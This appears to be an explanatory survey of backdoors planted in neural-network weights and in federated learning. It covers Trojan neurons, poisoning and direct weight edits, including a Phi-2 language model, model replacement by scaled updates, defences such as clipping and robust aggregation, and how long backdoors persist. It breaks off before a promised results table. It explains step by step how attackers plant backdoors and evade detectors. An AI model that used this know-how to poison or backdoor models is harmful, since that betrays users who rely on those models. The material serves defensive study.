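# Backdoors planted in a model's weights, and how to assess them as the model changes

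## What it means for a backdoor to sit in the weights

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, an odd phrase in a sentence, or one person's face. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, with image classifiers, and have since planted them in speech recognisers, face-verification systems and large language models. A weight backdoor is a backdoor considered as a property of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what the model computes), however the attacker planted it.

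### Weights, neurons and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image or numbers that stand for words or parts of words in a text. The list passes through a series of layers, each made of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called its bias, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that turns every negative total into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a classifier, the last layer gives each possible label a score, and the label with the highest score is the output. The adjustable numbers are the weights and biases, together called parameters, though people in the field commonly call both "weights".

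During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, and it is what a developer uploads and a user downloads. Nobody writes down what any single weight is for. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an analyst can often find malicious logic in a program by reading it, whereas a network is a set of matrices whose meaning is implicit.

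Two measurements recur throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as probabilities over a test set:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

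ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label ]

Here f is the model, x a test input, y its correct label, and T the operation that adds the trigger. Anyone with a labelled test set can compute the first number, but computing the second requires T, which a defender who has just downloaded a model does not know. A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR above zero, because the formula counts an input that already belongs to the target class as a success. A perfect classifier of ten equally common digits with no backdoor therefore scores 10 percent, and one with two equally common classes scores 50 percent.

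### A backdoor made of one neuron

Take a classifier that chooses between two road signs, stop and speed limit. For a certain photograph of a stop sign it computes a score of 4 for stop and 1 for speed limit. An attacker now takes over one neuron whose inputs are four pixels in the corner of the image, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and gives it the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and a bias of −1.5:

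activation = max(0, p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄ − 1.5)

The attacker also sets the weight from this neuron to the speed-limit score at 10. With the rest of the photograph unchanged, the corner alone decides what happens:

| Corner pixels | Sum with bias | Activation | Stop score | Speed-limit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all dark | −1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| all bright | −1.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| only the first bright | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
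| bright, dark, bright, dark | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |

Only the last pattern, or something close to it, raises the sum above zero. The neuron then adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points to the wrong label's score, and the model labels the stop sign a speed-limit sign. A neuron that activates on the trigger and produces the backdoor behaviour is called a Trojan neuron.

If we test the model on 10,000 ordinary photographs, none of which has the corner pattern, the neuron outputs zero every time, so every score is the same as it would be without the neuron and clean accuracy doesn't change. If three of the photographs contained the pattern by accident, accuracy could shift by at most 0.03 percentage points. The ASR, however, depends on how much the neuron adds to the target class's score when the pattern is present, which the clean test doesn't measure. A stop sign that scores 7 for its correct class and 1 for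 the target class is still classified correctly when the pattern is added, because the neuron raises the target score only to 6. If the attacker doubles the outgoing weight to 20, the target score rises to 11 and the sign is misclassified, but the clean result stays the same.

The attacker must choose a neuron that contributes little to the model's output, because repurposing an important one would reduce accuracy. A neuron is called dormant if removing it barely changes the output on ordinary inputs. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that repurposes dormant neurons in language models.

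Real networks are less tidy than this, but early measurements show the same pattern. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to give a chosen wrong answer when one corner pixel was bright. They tried all 90 pairings of true digit and false label. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the backdoor, and on triggered images the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09 percent of the time. They also trained networks on American road signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and more than 90 percent of stickered stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs. In one of the road-sign networks, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last stage that extracts visual features) that were active if and only if the trigger was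 in the picture.

The backdoor in the road-sign case was well hidden, but not perfectly. Average clean accuracy was 90.0 percent for the honest network and 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent for the three backdoored ones, depending on the sticker. In the worst of the three, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A buyer who checked each class separately against an honest network might have noticed a problem, but nothing in the clean results would have linked it to stickers.

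### Input, features and parameters

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) distinguishes three places to look for a backdoor, all of them better than test accuracy. Input space is the data that goes into the model. Feature space is the set of activations inside the model as it processes an input. Parameter space is the weights, which a defender can examine without running any input. The toy backdoor is visible in all three: as a striped corner in the picture, as an activation of 0.5 where other pictures give 0, and as a row of weights ending in an outsized 10.

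Attackers have mostly worked on hiding backdoors in the inputs and activations. They replaced visible patches with faint distortions of the whole image, and they added terms to the training objective that push the activations of triggered and ordinary inputs closer together. But whatever the trigger looks like, the behaviour has to be stored in the parameters. In a comparison of 12 attacks and 17 defences, Xu and Koffas found that well-disguised backdoors still left conspicuous neurons. For each neuron, they measured the difference between its output on an ordinary input and on the same input with the trigger added, then averaged the size of that difference over several inputs. Some neurons in backdoored models had values far above any in clean models. The calculation requires the trigger, so it can explain a known backdoor but can't be used to scan for unknown ones.

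Most weight backdoors still need a trigger in the input. The neuron in the example is stored in the weights, but it activates only when four particular pixels appear. Weight backdoors are distinctive because an attacker can plant them by editing the weights, with or without poisoned data, and a defender can find evidence of them in the checkpoint, even if the training data are gone or were never poisoned. The trigger can also be quite natural. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018) describes a face-verification attack in which the trigger is the attacker's own unaltered face.

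Some backdoors need no trigger in the input. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes one that uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. The attacker trains the network to give a target label whenever one chosen neuron is off, and leaves dropout running at a very low rate after deployment, so any clean image occasionally sets off the backdoor by chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about 46 percent of images had produced the target label at least once after 500 queries, and about 92 percent after 2,500. Those percentages count repeated tries, so they are not comparable with an ordinary ASR.

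### From poisoned data to edited weights

BadNets relied on poisoned training data. The attacker adds pictures with the trigger and a false label to the training set, and ordinary training on that set plants the backdoor. The paper also includes a direct edit to the weights. Gu and colleagues first retrained their backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs, and it scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 61.6 percent on triggered ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent. They then scaled up the weights leading into the trigger neurons of the original American network by hand and repeated the retraining. At one setting, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on triggered images and 68.3 percent on clean ones.

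In 2018, Liu and colleagues described an attack that does not need the original training data. The attacker takes a published model, picks an internal neuron, and designs a trigger that strongly activates it. The attacker then briefly retrains the later layers to link that neuron to the desired output. In their example, the weight between the two rises from 0.5 to 1, while other weights into the same output shrink so that ordinary inputs do not also produce it. Across five networks, including face, speech and driving models, the attack added 2.35 percent to the test error on average, and triggered inputs produced the intended output about 97 percent of the time.

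Dumford and Scheirer planted backdoors without any training. Their attacker, having broken into a computer that runs a face-verification network, makes random changes to a small share of the weights in one layer, tests the result, and keeps the version that most often accepts the attacker as a chosen enrolled user. This crude search worked only some of the time. Of 150 pairs of impostor and target, 15 percent yielded a network that accepted the impostor at least 40 percent of the time while accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. The best few networks accepted the impostor about 75 percent of the time.

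Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, tested how far individual weights have to move to plant a backdoor. They retrained finished models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, but kept every weight within a fixed distance of its old value. On models that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the tightest limit gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 52 percent, which is just the starting point for two classes. A limit ten times looser gave 92 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 80.0 to 75.8 percent. Loosening the limit tenfold again raised the ASR to 100 percent, and clean accuracy recovered to 78.9 percent. For a defender who watches accuracy, the backdoor was therefore harder to notice at the loosest limit than at the middle one.

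Since then, the edits have come to change fewer parameters, and the tools have become more general. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion parameters, that changes only about 5,600 of them (0.0002 percent). *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose language model can make such edits itself.

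### Who can write to the weights

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, order the possibilities by what the user hands over. Someone who supplies only a dataset influences the weights indirectly, and the user can still clean the data and control the training. An outside company that runs the training controls both. Someone who supplies the finished model controls everything up to the moment of use. As Gu and colleagues observe, an outside trainer need not train at all and may simply set parameters by hand. Several other people are in a position to change the numbers:

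- A participant in shared training sends in an update, a set of weight changes, which a server combines with everyone else's (by averaging them, in the commonest scheme).
- A publisher on a model hub such as Hugging Face can download a good model, edit it and upload it again. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) adds that the publisher may choose a name that users will mistake for the original.
- The publisher of an adapter distributes a small file of weight changes for users to add to a model they already trust. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that backdoored adapters spread as people merge and re-upload them.
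- An insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can alter the model in a running system.
- Whoever controls storage can alter the saved file. Garg and colleagues mention a hacked hosting server, and Abbasi and colleagues survey attacks that flip individual bits in a machine's memory.

The obvious precaution is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Dumford and Scheirer recommend it against tampering with a deployed model, but they also list ways around it. For example, an intruder with deep enough access can direct the check to a preserved copy of the clean file. A hash does not help against a dishonest publisher, because it only shows that the file is the one the publisher released. As Tanveer remarks, a checksum supplied with a malicious model does not show how the model behaves.

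Scanners for malicious files address a different problem. Some model formats can carry program code that runs when a user loads the file, which the safetensors format prevents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that a file can be free of malicious code and still hold malicious behaviour in its weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* claims that no scanner could ever distinguish such behaviour from any other capability before the trigger appears, which seems too strong. The conspicuous neurons that Xu and Koffas found are evidence that a planted rule can leave traces in the weights, although they were in image classifiers and so don't establish this for language models.

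### The state of the model

Checkpoints are rarely deployed unchanged. A checkpoint's model state is the condition of its weights at the time of a test: the stage of training, the numerical precision, any pruning, any adapters attached, and any later fine-tuning or merging. Each of these can strengthen, weaken or activate a backdoor, and the neuron from the road-sign example illustrates how.

- Fine-tuning continues training on new data. Plain gradient descent, the standard training method, does not move the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on every example, so if the new photographs never contain the striped corner, the backdoor stays exactly as the attacker left it.
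- Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. Suppose the attacker had chosen weights of ±0.8 and a bias of −1.7. The trigger then gives 1.6 − 1.7, which is below zero, and the model has no working backdoor. Round every number to the nearest half and the weights become ±1 and the bias −1.5, which is the working backdoor from the table.
- Pruning deletes weights or neurons that seem to contribute little. Here it would remove the backdoor at no cost. Results on real networks depend on the method: in the tests of Xu and Koffas, one pruning defence cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 100 to about 1 percent and another only to 72.
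- An adapter, in the common form called LoRA, is a small low-rank set of weight changes (one that a few short lists of numbers can encode), stored apart from the base model and added to it. If the changes that create the Trojan neuron are in the adapter, a test of the base model alone will find nothing.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging. Average the backdoored network with a clean one that has zeros in the same places, and both the neuron's activation and its outgoing weight halve. The trigger now adds 1.25 points instead of 5, and the stop sign in the photograph is a stop sign again.

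An attack success rate (ASR) therefore applies only to the version of the model on which it was measured. Tanveer makes the same point about edits to base weights, saying that testers must measure whether the edits persist through fine-tuning, merging or conversion rather than assume that they do. Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging also each write a new file, which no longer matches the publisher's checksum.

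## A single poisoned update in federated learning

A participant in shared training receives a copy of the shared model, trains the copy on its own data, and sends back an update, but has no direct access to the shared model itself. In federated learning, the most studied form of shared training, the data never leave the participants' machines and a central server combines the updates. In other schemes, participants combine updates among themselves without a server. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three commercial uses of federated learning: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank. The participants in a keyboard's training are phones, and nobody can guarantee that all of them are trustworthy.

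### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks m of the n participants at random and sends them the current shared model, G.
2. Each of them trains its copy on its own data and arrives at a local model, Lᵢ.
3. Each sends back its update, Lᵢ − G.
4. The server adds up the updates, multiplies the total by η/n, and adds the result to G.

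As a formula:

G(new) = G + (η/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − G)

The sum runs over the m participants in the round, and η is the global learning rate, which the server's operator chooses. This aggregation rule is called federated averaging. If η equals n/m, the new model is the average of the local models. With n = 100, m = 10 and η = 1, the shared model moves a tenth of the way toward that average, and each update is multiplied by one hundredth. Many systems also give more weight to participants who report more training examples.

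Participants' data differ a lot. One person types about football and another about knitting, so their honest updates point in different directions, and averaging evens out the differences. The server doesn't see the data and can't check how a participant produced its update.

### From dilution to replacement

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) is the founding case. It starts with the obvious attack, in which a malicious participant poisons its own data, as in BadNets, and then trains as instructed. This doesn't work well, and the Trojan neuron from the road-sign example shows why. That neuron has input weights of +1 and −1, a bias of −1.5 and an outgoing weight of 10. Suppose that all of these are zero in the shared model and that no other participant changes them. If the attacker's update counts for one hundredth of the combined update, the new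 shared model has input weights of +0.01 and −0.01, a bias of −0.015 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The trigger now gives an activation of 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005, which adds 0.0005 points to the wrong label's score instead of the 5 the attacker wanted. Honest updates in later rounds soon overwrite even this small effect.

But a participant is free to send any numbers it likes. Say the attacker has trained a model X, which does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor, and wants the next shared model to be X. Putting X on the left of the averaging formula and solving for the attacker's own submission L* gives:

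L* = (n/η) × X − (n/η − 1) × G − Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the other participants

The attacker doesn't know the last term. Late in training, however, the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero, which leaves:

L* − G ≈ (n/η) × (X − G)

With n = 100 and η = 1, the attacker multiplies its update by 100. For the toy neuron, it sends changes of ±100, −150 and 1,000. The server divides these by 100, and the shared model ends up with the working neuron. The rest of the model also becomes X, apart from one hundredth of the updates the honest participants sent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. Unlike someone who poisons a dataset, the attacker controls the whole training process, but only for one participant.

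### The CIFAR-10 and Reddit experiments

For the image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked 10 participants per round. The backdoor made the model label cars as birds when the picture had a particular natural feature: green paint, a racing stripe, or a vertically striped wall behind the car. Only the attacker had such pictures, between 12 and 30 for each feature. The team reserved three per feature for testing and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. Because each feature was tested on variations of only three photographs, the results are weaker evidence about cars with that feature in general.

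The second experiment trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 Reddit users counted as one participant, with 247 posts on average, and the server picked 100 participants per round. The backdoor made the model suggest a particular word after a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". An ordinary user who types the phrase sets off the backdoor, so nobody has to tamper with the input.

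One scaled update in one round raised the ASR to almost 100 percent in both experiments without reducing accuracy on the main task. The ASR declined over the following rounds, at a rate that depended on the trigger and on how far training had progressed before the attack. Data poisoning in a single round planted no backdoor. A single update could also plant backdoors for ten trigger sentences, each with an ASR of at least 90 percent, while main-task accuracy dropped by less than 1 percent.

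The team also let the attacker control a fixed share of the participants and averaged the ASR over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1 percent of the participants achieved as high an ASR as data poisoning with 20 percent. That experiment had 100 participants, so 1 percent is a single participant, whom the server would pick about ten times in 100 rounds. On Reddit, controlling 8 users, or 0.01 percent of the participants, gave an average ASR of 50 percent. The server would pick one of those 8 about once in 100 rounds, so most of that average must come from rounds in which no attacker took part.

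The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many Reddit users data poisoning would need to match the effect of model replacement. The figure is 400 in the introduction and 2.5 percent, which would be about 2,080 users, in the results section. Model replacement needs 50 times fewer participants by the first figure and 260 times fewer by the second.

### What the server can look for in an update

Scaling makes an update conspicuously large. Size is usually measured by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the update. For the toy neuron, scaling raises the update's norm from 10.3 to about 1,030.

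Norm clipping acts on exactly this. The server sets a limit M, shrinks any longer update until its norm is M, and leaves the others alone. The largest shift that one update can cause is then M times the weight of that update in the average. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used 30 participants per round, η = 1 and, in their strictest test, M = 3:

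largest shift = 3 × 1/30 = 0.1

At that rate, an attacker would need at least 103 rounds to plant the toy neuron, even if it took part in every round and no honest update counteracted its own. Limits of 5 and 10 allow shifts of 0.17 and 0.33. Clipping at 3 has little effect on honest participants, because in most rounds 90 percent of their updates had norms below 2. Several attackers in the same round can add their shifts together, so clipping protects the model less as attackers make up a larger share of the participants.

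Sun and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, using a backdoor that made the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. One attacker took part in every round. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 failed to stop it.

Adding noise can help where clipping alone falls short. After averaging, the server adds a small random number to every weight to mask what is left of the poisoned update. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for limiting what a model reveals about any one participant. In the digit experiment, a clipping limit of 5 and a little noise noticeably weakened the backdoor without much harm to accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a less encouraging result in their test on Reddit, with 1,000 participants per round. The backdoor still worked when the attacker held 5 percent of the places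 in a round, and clipping and noise strong enough to stop it also damaged the word predictor. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the attacker in the digit experiment held a smaller share, one place in 30, or 3.3 percent.

A different approach is to replace the average with a statistic that outliers can't drag so far. Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 100 to one weight. The average is 20.14 but the median is 0.2. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, also gives 0.2. A rule called Krum compares whole updates and keeps only the one that lies closest to its neighbours. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared what such rules cost when nobody attacks, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants and uneven data:

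| Aggregation rule | What the server does | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | averages all updates | 86.6 |
| Norm clipping | shrinks long updates, then averages | 86.6 |
| Trimmed mean | drops extreme values of each weight, then averages | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | averages several updates that lie close together | 86.2 |
| Median | takes the middle value of each weight | 84.2 |
| Krum | keeps one update | 46.9 |

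The median lowered accuracy more on Reddit, where the word predictor's accuracy fell from 19.3 to 16.2 percent. Krum's accuracy is a less serious problem than its use of only one update, which means that an attacker whose model lies near the middle of the submitted models can have it adopted undiluted, without scaling it up.

Clustering methods compare the direction of updates as well as their length. FLAME, a defence from 2022, groups updates by the angles between them and discards those outside the main group. It then clips the rest to the median norm and adds noise. Such methods rely on honest updates resembling one another, but federated learning exists partly to learn from people whose data are unusual, so an update from someone who writes in a rare dialect may look more suspicious than one from a careful attacker. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez,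 Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), also concludes that uneven data weaken both robust aggregation and differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the detector can train the poisoned model so that the detector classifies it as normal.

### Secure aggregation

All of these defences except noise need information about individual updates. Many federated systems deliberately withhold it because an update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it, such as what someone has typed. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the total of the updates.

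A simple version uses random masks that cancel out. Say participants A, B and C want to send changes of 0.2, 0.1 and 5 to one weight. A and B agree in private on a random number, 37, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 81, and B and C with 12:

| Participant | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +37 + 81 | 118.2 |
| B | 0.1 | −37 + 12 | −24.9 |
| C | 5 | −81 − 12 | −88 |
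| Total | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

The server gets the correct total but cannot work out what each participant proposed from the three numbers it receives. A total of 5.3 may stand out as large, but the server cannot determine whether C alone is responsible. In model replacement, even the total may look ordinary, because the attacker can choose an X close to the old model.

The server therefore can't take a median, run Krum or form clusters without a new protocol. Clipping is easier to adapt, because each participant can clip its own update and attach a range proof, a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within certain bounds. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that norm clipping now has efficient implementations of this kind.

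### How many attackers are realistic?

Sun and colleagues doubted that the original attack would work under realistic conditions. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main image experiments, only the attacker held pictures with the trigger. In Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of the sevens that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify, and their updates counteracted the backdoor. Even without a defence, the attack weakened when fewer than 1 percent of participants were malicious. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that a cleverer attacker might make better use of a clipped update than theirs had.

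In reply, *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) presented edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are unusual inputs that honest participants rarely have. It offered theory and experiments to show that federated learning is vulnerable after all. A conference reviewer complained that the paper's baselines were limited to Krum and one other aggregation rule, so one of the researchers was optimistic in later describing it as the end of the argument.

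Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them from Google, examined how many participants an attacker could realistically control. Research on attacks commonly assumed that up to 25 percent of participants were malicious, and research on defences up to 50 percent. For a keyboard with about a billion installations, 25 percent means 250 million phones. They argue that an attacker who only tampers with data on the phones might reach 0.1 percent of participants. Sending arbitrary updates requires breaking into the phones' software, and they put the limit for that at about 0.01 percent, which is still 100,000 phones for the same keyboard. At their estimate of $25 per device, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. An insider at the app's maker could reach a much larger share, but would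 probably control the server as well.

With these shares, they tested attacks that try to lower a model's accuracy on every input, and concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, but their results are more mixed. With plain averaging and 0.01 percent of participants malicious, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on a set of handwritten characters. The evidence for robustness is stronger with simple defences such as clipping, where accuracy fell by less than 1 percent in most settings even when 1 percent of participants were malicious. They also report that, as of 2021, deployed systems used only plain averaging.

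These accuracy results don't show whether backdoors are practical, because changing a model's answer to one rare sentence is easier than spoiling all its answers, and harder to notice. The estimates of what share of users an attacker could plausibly control still apply, and they can be compared with the Reddit experiment. Data poisoning needed 0.5 or 2.5 percent of users, well above the 0.1 percent that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible for that kind of attack. Model replacement needed 0.01 percent, which is right at their limit for attacks that tamper with the update itself. Model replacement therefore remains plausible against a system that only averages updates, at least for triggers that honest users seldom type.

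Clipping reduces the risk from a single poisoned update. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round and 0.01 percent of all phones are malicious, it picks a malicious phone once every ten rounds on average, and that phone's update can move the model by at most a thousandth of the clipping limit. Neither team tested this exact combination of settings with a backdoor.

A single dishonest participant makes up a larger share of a small federation. When hospitals or banks train a model together, there may be fewer than a hundred participants, and all of them take part in every round, so one dishonest member in a group of 20 is 5 percent of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unlikely to be a major risk, because such participants have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. Those are reasons to expect few attackers, but they are little help in predicting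 what an attack would do.

### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues examined federations of this small size, and assumed the worst. Their attacker sees every honest update before sending its own, and knows the aggregation rule and all its settings. They organise attacks by a single number, δ (delta), the distance between the expected average of the honest updates and the expected average of the poisoned ones:

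δ = ‖ E[average honest update] − E[average poisoned update] ‖

Clipping, robust averages and outlier detection work best when the poisoned update makes a large change, δ, to the weights. If δ is small, the update looks like an honest one. Another defence cleans the shared model after aggregation by fine-tuning it on a small set of trusted data. This easily erases a backdoor that changed the weights only slightly, but removing one that changed them a lot also means overwriting much of what the model has learned.

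Suppose that a filter catches everything with δ above 3 and that fine-tuning erases everything below 2. Together they still leave an attacker the range from 2 to 3, and either defence alone leaves more. If the fine-tuning erased everything up to 4, no gap would remain. Fenaux and colleagues argue informally that any single kind of defence leaves some range open. They also conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap completely, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

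They designed attacks against 13 existing defences and ran seven of them, on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. They then added fine-tuning to six of the seven defences (the seventh was the fine-tuning itself, which one attacker could defeat) and allowed up to 8 attackers. A defence counted as broken when the ASR passed 50 percent. The table omits a variant of median of means, which takes the median of several group averages, because it did no better than the original:

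| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | ASR with fine-tuning (%) | Clean accuracy with fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | more than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance between models and keeps the 30 percent of models that score best. The ASR and accuracy columns show results with 8 attackers for the three unbroken defences, and with the smallest number of attackers that succeeded for the other two.

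The failure of clipping doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because the conditions differ. The attacker here holds one place in 20 in every round and always sends an update with the largest norm the limit allows. According to Fenaux and colleagues, a limit low enough to stop that would also ruin the model's accuracy. Median of means fails because an attacker can change millions of weights at once, even though the median ignores all but slight changes to each one. A change of 0.001 to each of a million weights has a norm of 1, ten times what the strictest clipping in the digit experiment allowed for one update.

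The three successful combinations also held up on unevenly divided data and on a second set of images, handwritten digits. They are a real advance on the individual defences, but they have limits. One of them counts as a success with an ASR of 35.5 percent, although it held four older attacks, which were not tailored to it, below 4 percent. Clean accuracy was 75 to 80 percent, compared with 83 to 85 percent for an attacked model with no defence. The fine-tuning requires 2,000 trusted pictures, slightly fewer than one participant holds, and a keyboard company may find it awkward to collect the equivalent in private messages. Fenaux and colleagues also reason that the best attack on a filter is the best attack on the filter plus fine-tuning, so they can test the pairs with the attacks they built for the filters. This holds only if those attacks are the best possible, which nobody has shown.

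Newer detectors examine more closely what an update does to the model. MARS, from 2025, scores individual neurons in each submitted model for signs of a backdoor and separates the models by their highest scores. MASA, from the same year, makes each submitted model unlearn its main task on clean data. Backdoored models tend to show larger errors as they unlearn, because the weights that carry the backdoor are mostly inactive on clean inputs. Fenaux and colleagues describe ways to evade both detectors and two others from 2025, but left the experiments for later, so it is still unknown how well the four would work against a fully informed attacker.

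Secure aggregation further limits the choice of defenses, because FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics all compare participants' updates or models with one another. Fine-tuning needs only the finished shared model, so a server can use it with or without secure aggregation. Of the combinations in the table, only clipping with fine-tuning fits a system that hides individual updates by the means already described, and 4 attackers out of 20 were enough to defeat it.

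## How long a planted backdoor survives further training

A federated model keeps training after an attacker sends a poisoned update, and updates from honest participants gradually remove the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested whether the timing of the attack affects how long this takes. They trained their Reddit word predictor for 10,000 rounds and planted the "pasta from Astoria" backdoor at different points in training, each time with a single update.

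Backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared. Those planted after round 1,000, when the model's accuracy was levelling off, tended to last a long time. The paper describes round 1,000 as 90 percent of training time, which doesn't fit a run of 10,000 rounds. Perhaps the model had made 90 percent of its progress by then. The experiment covered only one trigger phrase, so the turning point may be different for other backdoors.

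### Why early backdoors fade

At the start of training, the model has not yet learned the patterns common to everyone's data, such as which words are frequent. The participants' updates therefore push the weights in similar directions and add up to a large change. Once the model has learned those patterns, each update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one person's data, and the updates largely cancel out.

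Suppose that 100 participants each send an update with a norm of 1. If all the updates point the same way, their average also has a norm of 1. If they point in unrelated directions, the average has a norm of only about 0.1, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. Over 100 rounds, steps of 1 in the same direction move the model 100 units, while steps of 0.1 in unrelated directions move it only about 1 unit from where it started. Real training falls between these extremes, but the weights move much further after an early backdoor is planted than after a late one. Model replacement relies on the honest updates cancelling out in the round of the attack, and it benefits again if they keep cancelling out in later rounds, because the backdoored weights then move less.

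Many federated models keep training while deployed, so an attacker has many chances to insert a backdoor late in training. A backdoor inserted early can still do harm if people use the model before it converges.

How long a backdoor survives also depends on its trigger. A backdoor that completed the common words "like driving" with "Jeep" faded sooner than most, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds. Among the image backdoors, the one for cars in front of striped walls did better than the one for green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest participants are more likely to have data resembling the common triggers, so their updates overwrite those backdoors. In the word predictor, 94 percent of the weights are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words. A participant changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so the embeddings of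 rare trigger words can go many rounds without changing.

The image models' ASR also fell after the attack and then rose again without further poisoning, which complicates any measurement of survival. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker trains slowly to stay close to the shared model, and most models close to it lack the backdoor. The next updates from honest participants therefore move the shared model out of its backdoored state, but it has already shifted towards backdoored models and often returns to a backdoored state later. A tester who checked the model only during the dip would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

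### Lifespan and the choice of threshold

The usual measure of survival is lifespan, the number of training rounds after the last poisoned update for which the ASR stays above a stated threshold. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, introduced it with a default threshold of 50 percent and this formula:

lifespan = max { t : ASR(t) > κ }

Here t counts rounds from the first one without the attacker, and κ (kappa) is the threshold. The paper's description in words uses the first time the ASR drops below the threshold, while the formula uses the last time it is above. The two are nearly the same if the ASR only falls. But if it goes 95, 40, 70, 60, 30, 20 over six rounds, it first drops below 50 percent in round 2, while the formula gives a lifespan of 4. For a model with a dip like the one in the image experiment, the formula is the safer choice for a defender.

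The threshold can matter more than the attack. Kaur, Murali Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, simulated four agencies that jointly train a model to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One agency, which held 38 percent of the participants' videos, planted a backdoor that made the model label such events as normal if the scene was dark. After the attack stopped, the team measured how long the ASR took to fall below various thresholds and stay there. They also counted all the later rounds in which it was at or above each threshold. The most persistent version of the attack gave these results:

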